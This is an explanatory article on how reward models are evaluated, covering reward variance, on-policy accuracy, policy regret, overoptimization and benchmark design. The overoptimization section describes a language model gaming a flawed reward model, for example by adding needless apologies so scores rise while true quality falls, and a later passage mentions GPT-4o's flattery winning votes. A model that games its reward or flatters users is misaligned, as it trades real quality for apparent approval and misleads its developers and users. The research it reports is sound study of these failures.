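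Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than this. One group started from a different model than the language model they were training, such as a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used to train Tulu. Those two models share a Llama base model and differ only in their later training. The other group had learned only from the Skywork comparisons, whose prompts differ from the ones used in PPO. The mismatch in starting model hurt performance more, and the harm persisted when the researchers changed the penalty for moving away from the original language model.

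The same reward models could still do well in best-of-N, where they only had to choose among responses from an unchanged language model. In PPO, the language model changes in response to the scores and may start to write text unlike anything the reward model learned from. Malik and colleagues show that the mismatch matters, but they don't establish that this is the reason. They also found that other benchmarks correlated well with best-of-N and poorly with PPO. They advise applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own language model instead of downloading the reward model.

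### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Razin and colleagues identify another reason why accuracy can fail to predict how training goes. Reinforcement learning depends on how far apart the scores are, which pairwise accuracy doesn't measure. They measure this spread with reward variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, over the responses the language model tends to write for a given prompt.

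Suppose a language model writes three responses, A, B and C, equally often, and two reward models score them as follows.

| Response | True quality | Reward model S | Reward model L |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.49 | 0.2 |
| Pairwise accuracy | – | 100% | 67% |
| Reward variance | – | 0.00007 | 0.127 |

S ranks everything correctly, while L has B and C the wrong way round. In the simplest kind of language model, which has one adjustable number for each response, a training step changes that number in proportion to

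probability of the response × (its score − the mean score)

For response A, this is ⅓ × 0.01 with S and ⅓ × 0.5 with L, so L pushes A up 50 times as hard. After one step of size 1, the average true quality of the responses rises from 0.500 to 0.501 with S and to 0.541 with L. L wrongly ranks C above B, but that matters much less than how strongly it favours A.

Multiplying all of S's scores by 50 would fix this example, and researchers do put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. But a reward model can still have low variance even then. It may use most of its range to separate good responses from gibberish that the language model never writes, and give nearly equal scores to the responses that the language model does write. For the same reason, a reward model may work well for training one language model but train another slowly.

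Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −⅓. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower limit is ten times higher. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be slower, by any margin, than training with a very inaccurate one. The second proof covers only the simple kind of language model in the example, so they tested the idea on real language models.

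The researchers treated a high-quality reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth and trained five others to imitate its preferences. The five learned from different mixtures of on-policy pairs, which come from the language model that will be trained, and off-policy pairs, which come from other models. The researchers made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, so it had perfect accuracy and the lowest variance. When they used each reward model to train a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, the sixth produced slower improvement than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the imitations worked better than ArmoRM itself.

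Over the first epoch, reward variance correlated with the true improvement at 0.83, while accuracy on off-policy pairs correlated at −0.51. An average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial sixth reward model, so it doesn't establish a general rule. Accuracy matters more as training goes on. With an imperfect reward model, the true score stopped rising sooner and could then fall.

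Both kinds of test can also mislead when their responses come from models other than the one being trained. Of the five imitations, the one trained only on off-policy pairs scored highest on such pairs, at 76.2%, but only 58.7% on responses from the language model it was going to train. The one trained only on on-policy pairs scored 63.0% on off-policy pairs and 66.0% on that language model's responses. Public benchmarks use responses from other models, so they would rank the first imitation higher. Yet language models trained with reward models like the first learned poorly, and their scores from those reward models tended to rise without a rise in the true score.

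A developer can check for both problems before training starts. They can measure the reward variance by scoring a few dozen of the language model's responses to each prompt, and the on-policy accuracy by labelling some pairs of those responses. JudgeBench and PPE cannot provide these figures, because the figures depend on the language model being trained.

### How much of the improvement is real

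Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how much a developer loses by training on an imperfect reward model. They call this loss policy regret ("policy" is the usual term for the language model in training). It compares the true reward the trained model achieves with the most it could have achieved without moving further from its starting point. Since nobody can find that maximum, they used a substitute:

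share of the gain = (result with the reward model − start) / (result with the true reward − start)

If a language model scores 2 before training, 6 after training on the true reward, and 5 after training on the reward model, then the reward model produces 3/4 of the gain that the true reward does.

Wen, Lou and colleagues also had to use an artificial true reward. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, reversing a different share of the labels for each, then treated each model in turn as the truth and the other nine as attempts to match it. This gave 90 combinations. Accuracy had a correlation with the share of the gain of 0.75 in best-of-N and 0.64 in PPO, so it would account for about 57% of the variation in best-of-N and 41% in PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different results.

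Accuracy on maths prompts predicted the result on maths prompts less well with PPO than with best-of-N, with a rank correlation of 0.15 compared with 0.61. The researchers suggest that training on one kind of prompt affects the others. The results were scored by a reward model rather than checked against an answer key, so they don't directly show that correctness pairs fail to predict correct answers.

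The most useful pairs also differed between the two methods. For best-of-N, accuracy predicted the result best when the test paired a middling response with a poor one. For PPO, the best pairs were a very good response and a middling one, probably because PPO moves the language model towards responses near the top of the range. Correctness pairs may have a weakness here, because once most of a language model's answers are right, training depends on how the reward model ranks right answers against each other, which only preference pairs can test.

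Testing on responses from the language model being trained did not consistently improve the prediction, which seems to conflict with Razin and colleagues' result. This is probably because the two teams made their reward models differently. One team reversed labels at random, which makes a reward model worse on responses from every source, whereas Razin and colleagues trained theirs on responses from different sources.

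A simple model of random error shows what accuracy can tell a developer at best. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Let d be the variance of true quality divided by the variance of the scores. If selection raises the reward model's score by one point, true quality rises by d points on average, and

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d) / π

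At 75% accuracy, d is 0.5, so half of the apparent improvement is real, and at 90% accuracy about 90% of it is real. Under these assumptions, a developer would need to know only the accuracy, and true quality would never fall as scores rose.

In practice, training does reach a point where a reward model's scores keep rising while true quality gets worse. This is called overoptimization. Independent noise can't cause it, because it requires an error in the reward model that the language model can exploit repeatedly. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A language model trained on those scores can raise its reward by apologising even when no apology is needed.

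Pairwise accuracy barely drops when a reward model makes a mistake that is rare in the test. Suppose 1% of responses contain a pointless apology, which always makes a response worse. The reward model always ranks responses with the apology above those without it, but ranks all other pairs correctly. Only about 2% of random pairs contain one response with the apology and one without, so the reward model scores 98%. But best-of-16 will pick a response with the apology for 15% of prompts, best-of-64 for 47%, and best-of-1,024 for nearly all of them. Reinforcement learning can amplify the mistake further, because it makes the apologies themselves more common.

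### Pairs that predict overoptimization

Kim and colleagues looked for the kind of test that best predicts this. They used maths problems, where the true result is whether the answer is right. A language model wrote 1,024 responses to each of 500 problems, and they measured how good each of 14 reward models' picks were as N increased. For each reward model, they fitted one curve to its results and another to those of the best available picker, then divided the area between the curves by the area under the best picker's curve. A value of zero would mean that the reward model did as well as the best picker at every N.

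Measuring this takes more than 500,000 responses, so the researchers looked for a smaller test that could replace it. They tried 16 designs, which differed in the source and number of right and wrong solutions. The table shows the share of variation (r²) in overoptimization that five of the designs explained for one of the two language models they used.

| Right solutions | Wrong solutions | r² |
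|---|---|---|
| One, by a person | One, by GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.03 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, by GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.18 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, by a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One by GPT-4o, in three styles | One by GPT-4o, in three styles | 0.41 |
| Three, by randomly chosen models | Three, by randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

The first design, which RewardBench uses for maths, predicted almost nothing about performance in use, because a reward model can pick the right solution just by recognising human writing. Length is one clue, since human solutions averaged 219 tokens and GPT-4o's rewritten versions averaged 407. People write shorter solutions because they skip steps they can do in their heads. The fourth design, which follows RM-Bench, predicted performance better, but restyling one solution three times gives less variety than taking solutions from three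 models.

Kim and colleagues advise test builders to minimise differences between the right and wrong responses other than correctness. Pairs can still differ in length and layout, as long as no feature of style consistently marks the right response. The best designs achieved this by drawing both right and wrong responses from many models, so the responses varied a good deal. JudgeBench and PPE's correctness set achieve it by taking both responses in a pair from the same model. Arena votes don't meet this condition because the longer response tends to win, though that may be because it is often more complete.

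An earlier study by mostly the same team, *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, reached a similar conclusion with RewardMATH, which compares one right solution with several wrong ones. RewardMATH scores correlated strongly with the results of optimized language models, while RewardBench scores correlated only weakly.

A benchmark design that predicts overoptimization very well may not be the best predictor of training results. Among the 16 designs, one that explained about 90% of the variation in overoptimization explained 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained more than 83% of the PPO variation. The strictest scoring rule, which required every right solution to beat every wrong one, predicted best-of-N results well, but averaging over all the pairs worked better for PPO. Kim and colleagues conclude that test builders should check how well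 a benchmark predicts overoptimization, but should not try to maximise that.

Their evidence suggests that well-made correctness pairs predict a reward model's performance in use better than badly made ones, but it can't show whether correctness pairs predict it better than preference pairs. They chose maths to avoid disagreement about what people prefer, and their follow-up tests covered only code and safety.

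### A study that would measure both outcomes

A fair comparison of the two tests would have to measure both votes and correct answers for the same trained models. It would also need reward models whose scores on the two tests differ. If every reward model that is good at one is also good at the other, more training runs can't show which skill produced the result.

Adding more reward models to PPE's design would narrow the confidence interval only slowly. With 40 models, the interval around a correlation of 0.77 would still run from about 0.60 to 0.87, and Frick and colleagues stopped at nine because of the cost. Researchers could create the differences deliberately, and more cheaply, by training 12 reward models from one base model on different data, aiming for three in each of these groups.

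| | Low score on preference pairs | High score on preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Low score on correctness pairs | 3 | 3 |
| High score on correctness pairs | 3 | 3 |

Researchers would use all 12 reward models for best-of-N, DPO and PPO, with at least two language models. They would match the groups as closely as possible on reward variance and on-policy accuracy, because otherwise a reward model could do badly in PPO for reasons that neither test measures.

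For each resulting model, the researchers would record the share of new questions with a known answer that it answers correctly. They would also record the share of blind votes it wins from two groups: people who supplied none of the test labels, and experts who have time to check both responses and can see the answer key where one exists. The expert votes would show whether a gain in ordinary votes came from better responses or from something like GPT-4o's flattery.

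The two groups that score high on one test and low on the other matter most. If the group with high correctness scores produced more correct answers and the group with high preference scores won more votes, developers would need both tests and would have to decide how to weigh the two outcomes. If the high-correctness group also won more votes, the case for relying on preference pairs would be much weaker. If it won only the experts' votes, preference pairs would still be the better guide to what ordinary users choose, but not to what they would choose after checking the responses.
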